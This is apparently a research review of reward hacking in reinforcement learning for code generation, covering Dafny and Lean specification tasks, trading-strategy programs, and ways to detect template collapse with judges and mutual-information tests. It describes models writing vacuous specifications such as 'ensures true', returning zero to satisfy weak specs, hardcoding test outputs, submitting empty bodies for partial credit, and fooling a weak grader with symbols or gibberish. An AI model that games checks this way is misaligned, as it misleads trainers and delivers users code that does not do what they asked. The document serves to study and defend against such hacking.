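The table gives the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks used. A problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass every test.

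| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Tests, format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format, syntax | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, similarity | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, static checking | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| All five | 9.9 | 11.1 |

During training, the format and syntax terms soon came close to their maximum, while the test score stayed low and erratic. The total reward grew with each added term, partly because a term that is never negative can only raise a sum. But the test score did not grow with the total, so a trainer watching only the total would have overestimated the model's progress.

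A reward term that is easy to satisfy affects training only while programs in the same group differ on it. Once all ten programs in a group parse, the syntax term adds the same amount to each and no longer affects how they compare. But if none of the ten passes any tests, the other terms determine the whole update. That can help a model that rarely gets a training signal from the tests, and Dream-Coder improved with most combinations of terms, but DiffuCoder got worse with all of them. Ouyang and colleagues used one random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

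The runs with a single reward term show that a reward computed without the request does not always lead to a template. The syntax term, like the technical reward, is computed without the request. Yet DiffuCoder trained on syntax alone solved 52.0% of the short problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 53.9% when trained on tests. Training on format alone gave 65.2%. A model that repeated one program could not have reached these scores.

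The model likely didn't settle on a template because honest programs already parsed most of the time, so a template would have gained little reward. The KL coefficient of 0.01 and the single pass through the data also limited how far training could change the model. Syntax training did worse on LiveCodeBench, scoring 7.3%, about half the score from training on tests.

### Specifications that promise nothing

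Formal specifications allow an even simpler template than trading code does. A specification states which inputs a program accepts and what must be true of its output. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that can prove a program meets its specification. The specification `ensures true` places no condition on the output, so it can pass verification for any program.

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind *FormaRL*) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. To measure whether a specification is strict enough, they ran each program and then altered its output. For example, a program that finds the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 returns 5, and a good specification rules out an altered output of 100.

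*SpecRL* adds up its reward in stages, each counting only if the previous one succeeded: 0.05 for usable output, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verification, and up to 0.50 for the share of altered examples that the specification rejects. Under these weights, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious specification that compiles but fails verification would earn 0.20. The model could therefore settle on vacuous specifications and take a long time to return to useful ones. To prevent this, *SpecRL* gives a reward of 0 to vacuous specifications such as `ensures true` or `requires false`, which accepts no input. It also gives 0 for changing the program or for using `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof.

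A weak specification that guarantees very little can still get past the ban. If it verifies and rejects a tenth of the altered examples, it earns 0.55. To earn more than that on average from serious attempts, a model would need more than 44% of them to verify, even if they all compiled and the verified ones rejected every altered example. After training, only 10.4% of the largest model's attempts on the main benchmark verified. Still, the share of altered examples rejected rose at all four model sizes, so the models did not settle for nearly empty specifications. The last stage of the reward helps because it gives a higher score to the stronger of two specifications that both verify.

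An ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model removed the last two stages in turn. The figures are percentages for single attempts on the main benchmark.

| Training | Verifies | Altered examples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.72 | 17.80 |
| Full reward | 4.42 | 22.24 |
| Without altered examples | Below 4.42 | 19.11 |
| Without verification | Below 1.72 | 29.42 |

Training without verification had a similar effect to the consistency-only run in *FormaRL*. The specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer of them were provable. Training without the altered examples was much less harmful than removing the consistency check in *FormaRL*, and the specifications were still slightly stronger than before training. The ban may explain this difference because it ruled out the simplest template, but no run tested this by removing the ban. The KL coefficient of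 0.001 was probably too small to explain it alone.

The altered examples also avoid a weakness of yes-or-no checks, which give a model no incentive to improve an answer that already passes. In one case, a program searched a list for an item. The reference specification covered only the answer "found" and rejected two of eight altered examples. A model trained to produce anything provably stronger than the reference wrote a specification that rejected five, while the model trained on the altered examples wrote one that rejected all eight. A semantic judge that only accepts or rejects trading programs has the same weakness, because a program with an undetected error already receives full reward.

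### A staged reward and its loopholes

Staged rewards can restore a training signal when every answer in a group fails, but they can also reward shortcuts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *AUXSPEC* while training models with 9 and 27 billion weights. In one task, the model was given a programming problem in English and had to write a Lean specification of the correct outputs, along with a version that could be run on test cases. In a second task, it had to write the program itself.

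Before reinforcement learning, the two models wrote acceptable specifications in 10.1% and 18.7% of single attempts. The reward depends on the first check that an answer fails:

| First failed check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 0 |
| Compilation | 0.1 |
| Running the tests correctly | 0.2 |
| Keeping the given test cases unchanged | 0.1 |
| Not being a tautology | 0.1 |
| Overall quality | 0.4 |
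| None | 1 |

Here a tautology is a specification that restates a way of computing the answer instead of defining what makes an answer correct. Language models perform the last two checks.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what percentage of the 16-answer groups contained different rewards and could therefore contribute to the update.

| Task and model | Staged reward | All-or-nothing reward |
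|---|---|---|
| Specifications, 27B | 91.6 | 59.4 |
| Specifications, 9B | 91.3 | 50.9 |
| Programs, 27B | 59.9 | 41.9 |
| Programs, 9B | 73.0 | 49.3 |

The right-hand column comes from rescoring answers from the staged runs. No model was trained on the all-or-nothing reward, so the comparison measures how often each reward gives a signal but not which one produces the better model.

A reward can also favour the wrong output. In the trading example, even a tiny reward for trading favoured the template once GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation. *AUXSPEC* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so small rewards have only a small effect. It also gives a tautology no more than a failure to compile, and less than a specification that fails a test. With a reward of 0.3, tautologies would have had a positive advantage in groups without a fully successful answer. At 0.1, their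 average advantage was negative in every group. For trading code, this suggests that a program that trades but ignores the request should earn no more than a faithful program that crashes.

The same study gave correct but slow programs partial credit of 0.5, which at first made them more common. For the 27B model, they rose from 14.5% of correct programs in the first 20 steps to 67.4% in steps 81 to 100, then fell to 0.4% by the end, once fast programs had become common enough to outscore them. The 9B model found fast programs less often, and its share of slow programs was 30.4% at the end. This fits the expectation that a weaker model relies on a fallback for longer, but the 27B run also included practice in repairing slow programs, which the 9B run did not.

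*COBALT* (2026), which trains models to improve a program over several attempts, reports a similar problem with rewarding the share of tests passed. In preliminary trials, models learned to keep producing partly correct programs, so the final design used a staged reward instead.

The staged reward in *AUXSPEC* created further loopholes, and a separate rule closes each one:

| Shortcut | Consequence |
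|---|---|
| Writing tests that pass whatever the answer contains | These tests don't count, and an answer with too few tests earns 0.1 |
| Using Lean commands that skip the required checks | Counts as a failure to compile, 0.1 |
| Writing a test that cannot run | Counts as a failure to compile, 0.1 |
| Changing a given test case | 0.1 |
| Treating test inputs as special cases or copying the test cases into the program | 0 |
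| Declaring a test value to be invalid input | 0 |
| Returning a faulty answer unchanged when asked to repair it | 0 |

### Bans compared with a judge

*AUXSPEC* also tests whether such rules can replace a judge. Wang and colleagues trained the 9B model without the language-model judges, giving full reward to every answer that passed the test cases. They describe this as removing one component, so the bans presumably stayed in force. The model learned to restate the given test cases as the specification, which none of the bans prevented. Tautologies rose from 1.9% of specifications at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150.

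The exploit appeared late in training. Success on single attempts rose from 10.1% to 35.8% by step 100, then fell to 20.0% by step 150, while the training reward kept rising. Near the end, the reward accepted 84.7% of the specifications written in training. On Verina, a separate benchmark that compares specifications with expert-written ones on test cases, the final model scored 88.4% when the prompt included test cases and 52.0% when it didn't, so the judges' taste doesn't fully explain the decline. Stopping this run at step 100 would have kept most of the benefit, whereas the compiler-only model in *FormaRL* collapsed quickly. The trading model could either improve before it declines or collapse quickly.

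Judges could not replace the tests either. A run that kept the judges but never executed the test cases solved 34.4% of the program-writing tasks after about 4,100 training prompts, compared with 65.0% for the run with the full reward. The judges approved programs that looked right but gave wrong outputs. This is a reason to keep the backtest in a trading-code reward after adding a semantic judge, and to be cautious about a judge that only reads the code.

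A ban takes little compute and is deterministic, but its author has to know the shortcut in advance and describe it precisely enough for a program to detect. For example, a ban on the text `ensures true` doesn't necessarily cover `ensures 1 == 1`, which is also always true. A judge can reject both without having seen either before, but it can also make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit.

Bans have a further problem in trading code. `False` is a wrong translation of any ordinary theorem, and `ensures true` is a useless specification for any program, so a rule can reject them without looking at the request. A moving-average crossover, however, is the right answer to some requests, so banning it everywhere would punish faithful programs. The policy could also still switch to another template.

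A better rule would check the program against the request. For example, it could require an RSI whenever the request mentions one, which would stop the plain crossover, although the policy could still compute an RSI and never use it. Another rule could penalise near-identical programs submitted for different requests. Its author would not need to know what the template looks like, but would have to choose a similarity cutoff. That cutoff is hard to choose because two faithful RSI programs may differ only in their thresholds, while a template may vary its moving-average periods from one request to the next.

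The altered examples in *SpecRL* suggest a check based on the program's behaviour. A trainer could construct a price history in which the RSI falls below 30 on a known day while the two moving averages never cross. A program that followed the request would buy after that day, while one that used the moving-average crossover would not trade. Adding an unused RSI calculation or a helpful comment would not change the result. The trainer would need to know when the requested strategy should trade, which is hard to establish for a vague request, but would not have to anticipate the template.

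## Training logs and measures of whether output follows the request

Khoroshilov and colleagues did not publish what their model wrote as its reward rose. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) includes such a record for a few programming tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification.

### Proofs of weak specifications

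A Dafny proof covers every input that the specification allows, which is far more cases than a test or a backtest covers, but it shows only that the program meets the specification. In Tan's tasks, the prompt contains a problem in English and a finished specification, and the model writes the body of the program.

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 of these tasks, with eight programs per group and no KL penalty. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if the program failed verification but compiled with verification switched off, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or bypassed the verifier also received 0.

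On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 within 430 steps. Tan describes this as a rise in verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the average includes the partial credit of 0.1 for programs that only build. If a share $v$ of the programs verify and a share $b$ only build, the average is $v + 0.1b$. Since $v + b$ cannot exceed 1, $v$ was at most 2.2% before training and between 53.4% and 58.1% at the peak. Most of the gain therefore came from programs that passed the verifier.

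Many of the programs that verified may still not have solved the problem. At each evaluation, the run saved the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks, and Tan read them. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero. The model set the result to zero, and the program verified.

Another task asked for the area left over on a farm. Its specification defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computes $ab - a - b + 1$, and required the result to equal its output. The model's whole answer was `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. Tan also found that the model settled on code that built but did not verify, which earned the partial credit.

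The cowbell program is the closest of these to the trading template, because returning zero passes every specification that asks only for a non-negative number, whatever the problem is. The farm program is a milder case. The model had to read the task to find the helper, and the user gets a correct program if the helper's formula is right. This shortcut follows the request, but it lets the model skip working out the algorithm, which the exercise was meant to make it practise.

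The model could not weaken the specifications, so it exploited those that were already weak. In *Re:Form* (2025), another Dafny project, the model wrote its own specifications and learned to write weak ones that were trivial to verify. *Re:Form* added a reward for specifications at least as precise as a reference specification.

Tan defines a hack rate as the share of verified programs that alter the specification or use a forbidden construct. Neither the cowbell program nor the farm program would count towards it, since both leave the specification intact. A check for tampering would also find nothing in the trading template.

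### Short and stable answers

On the five tasks, the amount of code the model added to each prompt shrank quickly, and its answers became more and more similar to the ones it gave at the end of training. Tan takes both as signs that the model was converging on repeated templates.

The similarity measure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares each answer with the final answer to the same task. It must equal 1 at the last checkpoint and would rise in any run whose answers stop changing, even if the final answers are five different correct programs. Detecting a shared template would require comparing answers to different tasks. Short answers fit the explanation better, since `result := 0` is about as short as a program can be, but a model that learns to leave out needless code also writes shorter programs.

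### Training on stricter tasks

To fix this, Tan changed the tasks instead of the reward. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark on its difficulty, how well its specification matched the English problem, and how much of the solution it gave away. Tan then dropped the tasks that were trivial, unfaithful or leaky, which left 1,149. These included 196 of the 677 tasks from the collection used in the first run.

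On the stricter tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Tan interprets the lower scores as a sign that reward had become harder to get without real skill. That is plausible, but the final score could also have been reached without a single verified program, since a policy that always submitted code that built but never verified would average 0.1. The thesis gives no breakdown that would show whether any programs verified. Reward on the training tasks also fell between steps 120 and 150, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline.

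A later run let the model see the verifier's error messages and try each task up to four times. The thesis's abstract reports that this raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these are different measures. The 9.7% is the earlier run's average reward, including partial credit, while the 31.1% is the share of tasks on which at least one of four attempts verified. When Tan scored the later run's best attempts on the earlier scale, they ended between 0.332 and 0.380, compared with 0.097 for the earlier run. The gap is much smaller at each run's best checkpoint, where the earlier run scored 0.247 and the later run scored between 0.337 and 0.393.

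The later run also used a 30-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, a different training system and a different reward, and Tan says the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the feedback. The change within the later run is easier to interpret. The larger model solved 5.4% of the tasks within four attempts before training and 31.1% afterwards.

Little of that gain came from repairing failed programs. In the logged validation episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. In the training logs, 558 episodes began with a failure, and in 293 of those the model went on to submit an empty or nearly empty answer. In one of the 293, the model first wrote a serious loop that Dafny couldn't verify, then submitted an empty body, `{}`, which built. Under the reward's rules, the empty body was worth 0.1, the same as the loop. Partial credit for building may therefore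 have encouraged an answer that fits any task, even after the filtering.

### Evidence from a handful of logs

The logs show that these shortcuts occurred and earned reward, which anyone can confirm by comparing the program with the specification. They don't show how common the shortcuts were, because the five tasks are 1.9% of the held-out set and Tan does not say how the run selected them.

The evidence about the cause is even weaker. No run changed only the reward or repaired only the weak specifications. The filtered run also drew on new sources and required a new output format, and Tan reports no repeated runs. If weak specifications caused the first run's gain, reward should have risen much more on tasks with low faithfulness scores than on the rest. Scoring the original held-out tasks with the same filter and plotting a separate reward curve for each group would test this without further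 training.

A hobbyist's forum post is weaker evidence still. The hobbyist rewarded Mistral-7B, a small language model, for the risk-adjusted profit of the machine-learning code it wrote for cryptocurrency trading. In 775 experiments, the model used one type of predictor 96% of the time and tried input features other than those it had been given only once. The prompt contained a complete working example with that predictor, and the post has no figures from before training, so the model may have been copying the example from the start. The request also never varied, so the result shows that the output was narrow, but not that it failed to follow the request.

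### Catching the exploit while reward rises

A trainer can't detect the exploit from the reward curve, because the exploit raises the reward. One way to detect it is to have a second, better judge score a sample of outputs at every checkpoint. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this in mathematics training, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters decided whether answers were correct. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 training questions. The two scores agreed until about iteration 450, when the training reward rose above GPT-4o's score. The policy had learned to fool the small model with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, so a fixed answer can earn reward even in mathematics if the checker is weak.

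The equivalent for trading code is to run the semantic judge on a sample of programs, without adding its verdict to the reward, and watch for a gap between the share of programs that trade and the share the judge accepts. This check is only as reliable as the judge.

A trainer could also look for known shortcuts early in the run, but a shortcut's initial frequency may not predict how common it becomes. *SimHack* (2026) describes a coding environment in which some programs passed only the example tests. Most of these were ordinary wrong solutions. Few had the expected outputs written into them, yet such hardcoding came to dominate training. One hardcoded program printed in the paper, for a grid-colouring problem, returns 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other size. The feedback described earlier, in which common passing answers become more common, therefore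 does not fully explain which answers spread.

*SimHack* tries to predict which training prompts are most likely to spread hacking to other prompts. For the trading template, requests for a moving-average crossover would be the first to examine, since the template actually fulfills them.

A trainer could also count near-copies among the policy's programs during training. Chernysh and colleagues removed duplicate strategies from their training data with MinHash, which estimates how much text two documents share by comparing short fingerprints. A trainer could use it to compare programs written for different requests. It is a concern if the policy writes the same program for the RSI, calendar and Snap requests, but not if it writes several similar programs for the RSI request alone. The size of the largest cluster is a better measure than the share of matching pairs, which grows too slowly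 at first. If a tenth of all programs are copies of one template, only about one pair in a hundred matches.

A text comparison can miss a template that varies from request to request, just as the similarity rule discussed earlier can. A more general approach is to measure how much the output depends on the request.

### Variety and dependence on the request

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, developed such a measure for language models that act over several turns, for instance in puzzles or on shopping sites. They study the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Trainers often monitor this text's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is. A choice between two equally likely texts has an entropy of one bit, and a choice between eight has three bits.

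Write $X$ for the prompt and $Z$ for the text. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures the variety among texts written for the same prompt. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the text reveals about the prompt that produced it. The usual entropy monitors track only $H(Z \mid X)$. Wang and colleagues distinguish four regimes according to whether each quantity is high or low.

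The same split works for trading if $Z$ is the program. The example uses four equally common requests: the RSI strategy, the monthly calendar strategy, the Snap strategy and a moving-average crossover. The table gives an imaginary policy for each regime, with both parts of the split in bits.

| Regime | What the policy writes | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | The right program for each request, in two equally likely versions | 1 | 2 |
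| Compressed reasoning | The right program for each request, always in the same version | 0 | 2 |
| Template collapse | A crossover for every request, in two equally likely versions | 1 | 0 |
| Low-entropy collapse | One identical crossover for every request | 0 | 0 |

Conditional entropy is the same for a policy that writes two good versions of each requested program and one that writes two versions of the crossover whatever the request. It is also the same for a policy that gives one right answer per request and one that gives a single answer to every request. Only mutual information separates the useful policies from the useless ones. The original report's phrase "the same working template" fits either of the useless policies, depending on whether the copies were identical.

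### The retrieval test

Nobody can compute the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test that needs no judge or second model. For each text the model wrote for a batch of prompts, they compute the probability the model assigns to that text after each prompt in the batch, and guess that it came from the prompt with the highest probability. Most guesses are right if the texts depend on their prompts. Otherwise, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/64, or about 1.6%, with 64 prompts.

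Suppose the trading policy starts by writing exactly one correct program for each of the four requests. A growing share $\alpha$ of its output then switches to the crossover regardless of the request.

| Share switched to the crossover, $\alpha$ | $H(Z \mid X)$, bits | $I(X;Z)$, bits | Correct matches, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 32.5 |
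| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the policy answers the RSI request with an RSI program 10% of the time and with the crossover 90% of the time. Only the RSI request can produce an RSI program, so the test matches that program correctly. A crossover has a probability of 0.9 after the RSI, calendar and Snap requests and 1 after the crossover request, so the test always assigns it to the crossover request. The test therefore matches every program written for the crossover request correctly, but only 10% of those written for the other three, which gives an accuracy of $(3 \times 0.1 + 1)/4 = 32.5\%$. With a complete takeover ($\alpha = 1$), every request produces the crossover, so the test can only guess at random and is right 25% of the time.

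Conditional entropy rises during the first half of the takeover because the policy now has two answers to most requests. A trainer who watched only entropy might welcome the added variety, but the mutual information falls from the start. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share $\alpha$ of the output comes from a source that ignores the prompt, the mutual information is at most $(1-\alpha)$ times its earlier value. At $\alpha = 0.9$, that limit is 0.2 bits, and the actual value is 0.15 bits.

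They also use a continuous version of the test. For $P$ prompts with $G$ texts each, its simplest form is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\left[\log p_\theta(z_{ik} \mid x_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p_\theta(z_{ik} \mid x_j)\right].$$

Each term compares a text's probability after its own prompt with its average probability over all prompts in the batch. In the example with $\alpha = 0.9$, an RSI program contributes 2 bits and a crossover program written for the RSI request contributes −0.04 bits.

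A template that repeats the request in a comment or uses it as the class name would be easy to match to that request, even if its trades were the same every time. A trainer should therefore strip comments and names before the test, or run all the programs on the same prices and compare their trades. Requests that differ only in an RSI threshold are hard to tell apart even with a policy that follows the request, so scores should be compared with the starting model's accuracy on the same requests. A high score doesn't mean that the programs are correct. A policy that wrote a crossover with different periods for each request would get a perfect score, so the test can supplement the semantic judge but not replace it.

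### How well the measure tracks performance

Wang and colleagues trained models on several tasks while varying the KL penalty, the entropy bonus, and the filter described below. Across runs, one version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The mutual-information measure also fell before task success did, so it could serve as an early warning.

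A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and the success rate and the mutual-information measure sometimes moved in opposite directions. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one method of selecting training data raised the success rate from 12.9% to 16.8% while the measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Another method kept the measure high, at 0.91, but its success rate was slightly lower, at 16%. The correlation may also partly reflect the filter, which tended to raise both quantities in the same runs.

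Two signals that are easier to measure, correct formatting and reasoning length, did worse. Models kept producing correctly formatted answers while their reasoning lost its connection to the prompt, much as a trading template keeps passing the technical checks. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight of the training runs shown, including a Sokoban run with the filter on, so shorter output alone is little evidence that a model has stopped following the request. The same applies to Tan's Dafny programs.

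### Low reward variance as a cause

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts for which every answer earns nearly the same reward. The part of the update that comes from the reward, $g_{\text{task}}$, is the average of each answer's advantage times $s$, the gradient of its log-probability. With advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

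$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s\rVert^2 \mid x\right]}.$$

When the rewards $R$ for a prompt vary little, the reward has little effect on the policy. The regularisation terms (the KL penalty and the entropy bonus) remain just as strong, and they don't depend on whether an answer suits the prompt. In measurements, the gradient from the reward grew with the variance of $R$, while the gradient from regularisation stayed flat.

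In a more direct test, they sorted Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on one quarter of the prompts. The model trained on the highest-variance quarter had a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the one trained on the lowest-variance quarter. The mutual-information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

Their remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and train only on the top ones that together account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. The table shows the highest success rate, in percent, that Qwen2.5-3B reached under two training algorithms. PPO is an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group.

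| Task | PPO | PPO, filtered | GRPO | GRPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 67.0 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions) | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

With the filter, average success across the tasks improved for every algorithm and model tested, though success did not improve on every task. In another FrozenLake run with GRPO, the filter lowered success by five percentage points. The prompts in that run all had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded data more or less at random.

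### Two causes of the same symptom

In *RAGEN-2*, the reward depends on the prompt. A Sokoban plan earns extra reward only if it moves the boxes in that particular puzzle, and the model drifts because the reward signal is too weak. The technical reward in trading does not depend on the request, so a strong signal can push the policy towards the template. For example, in a group with four crossovers that pass and four faithful attempts that crash, the reward variance is 0.25, the highest possible for rewards of 0 and 1, and every crossover has an advantage of +1.

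The variance filter would therefore keep this group ahead of almost any other. With the technical reward, the filter could even help the template take over faster, because on hard requests the template is often the only source of differences in reward.

Regularisation may also act differently in the two settings. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy that stays very close to its reference model keeps roughly the same mutual information, so a strong KL penalty should protect the ability to follow requests if the reference model has it. An entropy bonus does not protect this ability, because once the template dominates the outputs and all rewards are equal, the bonus would favour many wordings of the same crossover and entropy would stay high.

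A trainer who saw the same program come back for every request could separate the two explanations with a few tests:

| Test | If the reward omits the request | If low variance and regularisation are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the template's copies while it spreads | Clearly positive | Close to zero |
| Requests on which the template gains most | Those with mixed rewards | Those with nearly equal rewards |
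| Remove the KL penalty and the entropy bonus | The template still spreads, perhaps faster | The collapse weakens or stops |
| Train only on requests with high reward variance | Little or no help | The template recedes |
| Add the semantic judge and change nothing else | The template recedes | Little change, unless the judge also changes the variance |

The first two tests need only the logs of an existing run. The last adds a judge to the reward, as Khoroshilov and colleagues say they did. For a model like the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, adding the judge would lower the initial pass rate from 28.5% to 27.8% and, if all requests were equally hard, the reward variance from 0.204 to 0.201. Such a small change would be very unlikely to fix a collapse caused by low variance. If their model was similar and the two kinds of run differed only in the reward, the disappearance of the template suggests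 that the collapse occurred because the original reward did not depend on the request.

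## How well the semantic judge detects unfaithful programs

A semantic judge can keep the working template out of training only if it rejects programs that don't do what the request describes. For MintEval, Wang and colleagues ran the QuantCode-Bench judge, with its prompt unchanged, on programs whose behaviour they had already compared with a correct implementation. The judge rejected every program written for a different strategy but accepted every program that implemented the right strategy incorrectly.

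### Comparing trades instead of code

MintEval derives each request from a program, so every task comes with a correct implementation. A generator assembles this reference program from building blocks: an entry signal, a direction, a filter, a position-sizing rule and one to three layers of risk control, such as stops. A language model then rewrites the program as a message of 40 to 120 words in traders' slang. Automatic checks confirm that the message contains every parameter value. Another language model, given the message and a menu of the building blocks, correctly identified the ones used in the program for 780 of the 800 tasks. The model under test receives the message and a document that describes the programming interface and sets conventions, such as which price counts as the entry price.

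A simulator runs the reference program and the model's program on the same 15-minute Bitcoin prices, with the same trading costs. The main score, ActionMatch, is the share of active bars on which both programs target the same position. A bar is active if either program holds or targets a position. Without that restriction, long stretches in which neither program trades would raise every score.

A silent failure is a program that runs without error but has an ActionMatch below 0.9. Wang and colleagues call this cutoff a convention, and the count depends on it. GPT-5.4-mini, a low-cost model, failed silently on 65.5% of the 800 tasks at a cutoff of 0.8, 72.9% at 0.9 and 84.0% at 0.99.

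One silent failure they found concerns the stop, a price at which the program sells to limit a loss. Suppose the request sets the stop 2% below the entry price and the program buys at 100. The stop should stay at 98, but the faulty program moves it at every bar to 2% below the latest close. If the price falls by 1% per bar, a correct program sells at 98 during the third bar. The faulty program's stop falls with the price, so after ten bars it still holds a position that has lost almost 10%. Its code contains the right signal, a stop, and the 2% figure, so a reader can see the mistake only by following the stop from bar to bar.

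The judge was Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode switched off. It graded programs by two models on a subset of 200 tasks:

| Model that wrote the program | ActionMatch | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9 or more | 145 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Below 0.9 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.9 or more | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Below 0.9 | 120 | 0 |

The judge accepted all 363 programs, so its verdicts did not show which of them were correct. To check that it could reject a program, Wang and colleagues paired instructions with programs written for other tasks that used a different type of signal. The judge rejected all seven of these mismatched pairs.

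A moving-average crossover submitted for an RSI request is a mismatch of that second kind, so the judge would probably reject the working template too. But the judge would not train a model to place its stops correctly.

The complete set of checks should do somewhat better than the judge alone. Another silent failure in MintEval was a program meant to buy when the price breaks above its recent high. It included the current bar in that high, so it could never buy. QuantCode-Bench's trade check would stop this program before it reached the judge, whereas MintEval sent the judge every program that ran. The judge also seems to have received only the instruction and the program, without the document on conventions, so it may have lacked information needed to spot some of the mistakes.

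### What seven rejections can establish

Seven rejections out of seven is a small sample, and at 95% confidence the false acceptance rate could still be as high as 35%. That is above both break-even limits given earlier, which were about 26% for the untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and about 6% for Qwen3-1.7B. It would take ten rejections in a row to show that the rate is below the first limit, and about 50 to show that it is below the second.

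Pooling both kinds of error would be worse than having few controls. The judge accepted 175 of the 182 unfaithful programs it saw, or 96%, which is above the break-even limit for every model in the earlier table. Yet it could still remove the template, because every unfaithful program it accepted was of a different kind. The condition depends on the judge's error rate for the particular output that the policy has found.

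Other limits of the test may make the judge look better or worse than it would be in practice. All the tasks used one market and one period of price data, and many involved rules that depend on earlier trades, which are harder to check by reading than a plain RSI rule. The instructions stated every parameter, whereas an unrelated program can more easily look acceptable when the instructions are a vague forum post. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning is also well behind current models, so a newer judge might catch some of the misplaced stops. Most importantly for training, no policy had been trained on this judge's verdicts, so the programs contained only the mistakes that models make without such training.

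Even those mistakes could matter. Among the programs the judge accepted, 27.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 74% of GPT-5.4-mini's were silent failures. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, starting shares of 30% and 50% both led to a fall in correctness, but nobody has tested whether the same happens with trading code. Unlike the template, a silent failure can't answer every request, because it has to use the right indicators. But a habit such as computing stops incorrectly could spread across requests, because a program with that error earns the same judged reward as a correct one.

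Tests on ordinary code found similar oversights. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that the judge most often accepted bad code because it overlooked wrong behaviour, which accounted for 37% of cases. In one example, it overlooked a missing check that the description had explicitly asked for.

A stricter judge may reject correct programs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models to judge whether correct and buggy programs met their requirements, using more than 700 tasks and no test results. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more errors when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The judge in MintEval accepted all 188 correct programs. A trainer who rewrote its prompt to catch misplaced stops would need to check that it still accepted correct programs,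 since rejecting them lowers the reward for faithful attempts.

### The judge in FormaRL

*FormaRL*, which trained models to translate mathematics into Lean, provides more detailed measurements. Huang and colleagues took correct translations from existing datasets and made wrong ones by having a language model add, remove or change a condition or conclusion. Recall is the percentage of correct translations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the percentage of wrong ones that it rejects.

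| Judge | Recall, miniF2F | Specificity, miniF2F | Recall, ProofNet | Specificity, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.29 | 92.22 | 78.59 | 79.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.52 | 98.57 | 76.82 | 93.53 |
| GPT-4o | 84.22 | 97.95 | 72.51 | 90.84 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the judge in most of the training, and the smaller Qwen model graded the results. On ProofNet, the Qwen model wrongly accepted 20.3% of the altered translations, about three times DeepSeek-V3's rate.

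The altered translations resemble silent failures, since each is about the right theorem but contains an error. The Lean judges caught most of the altered translations, while the trading judge caught none of the silent failures. A theorem statement is only a few lines long, and checking it doesn't require following a stop through thousands of bars. The prompts also differ. The Lean judge had to confirm that the conditions and conclusion were exactly the same, while the trading judge looks for the key logic of the strategy.

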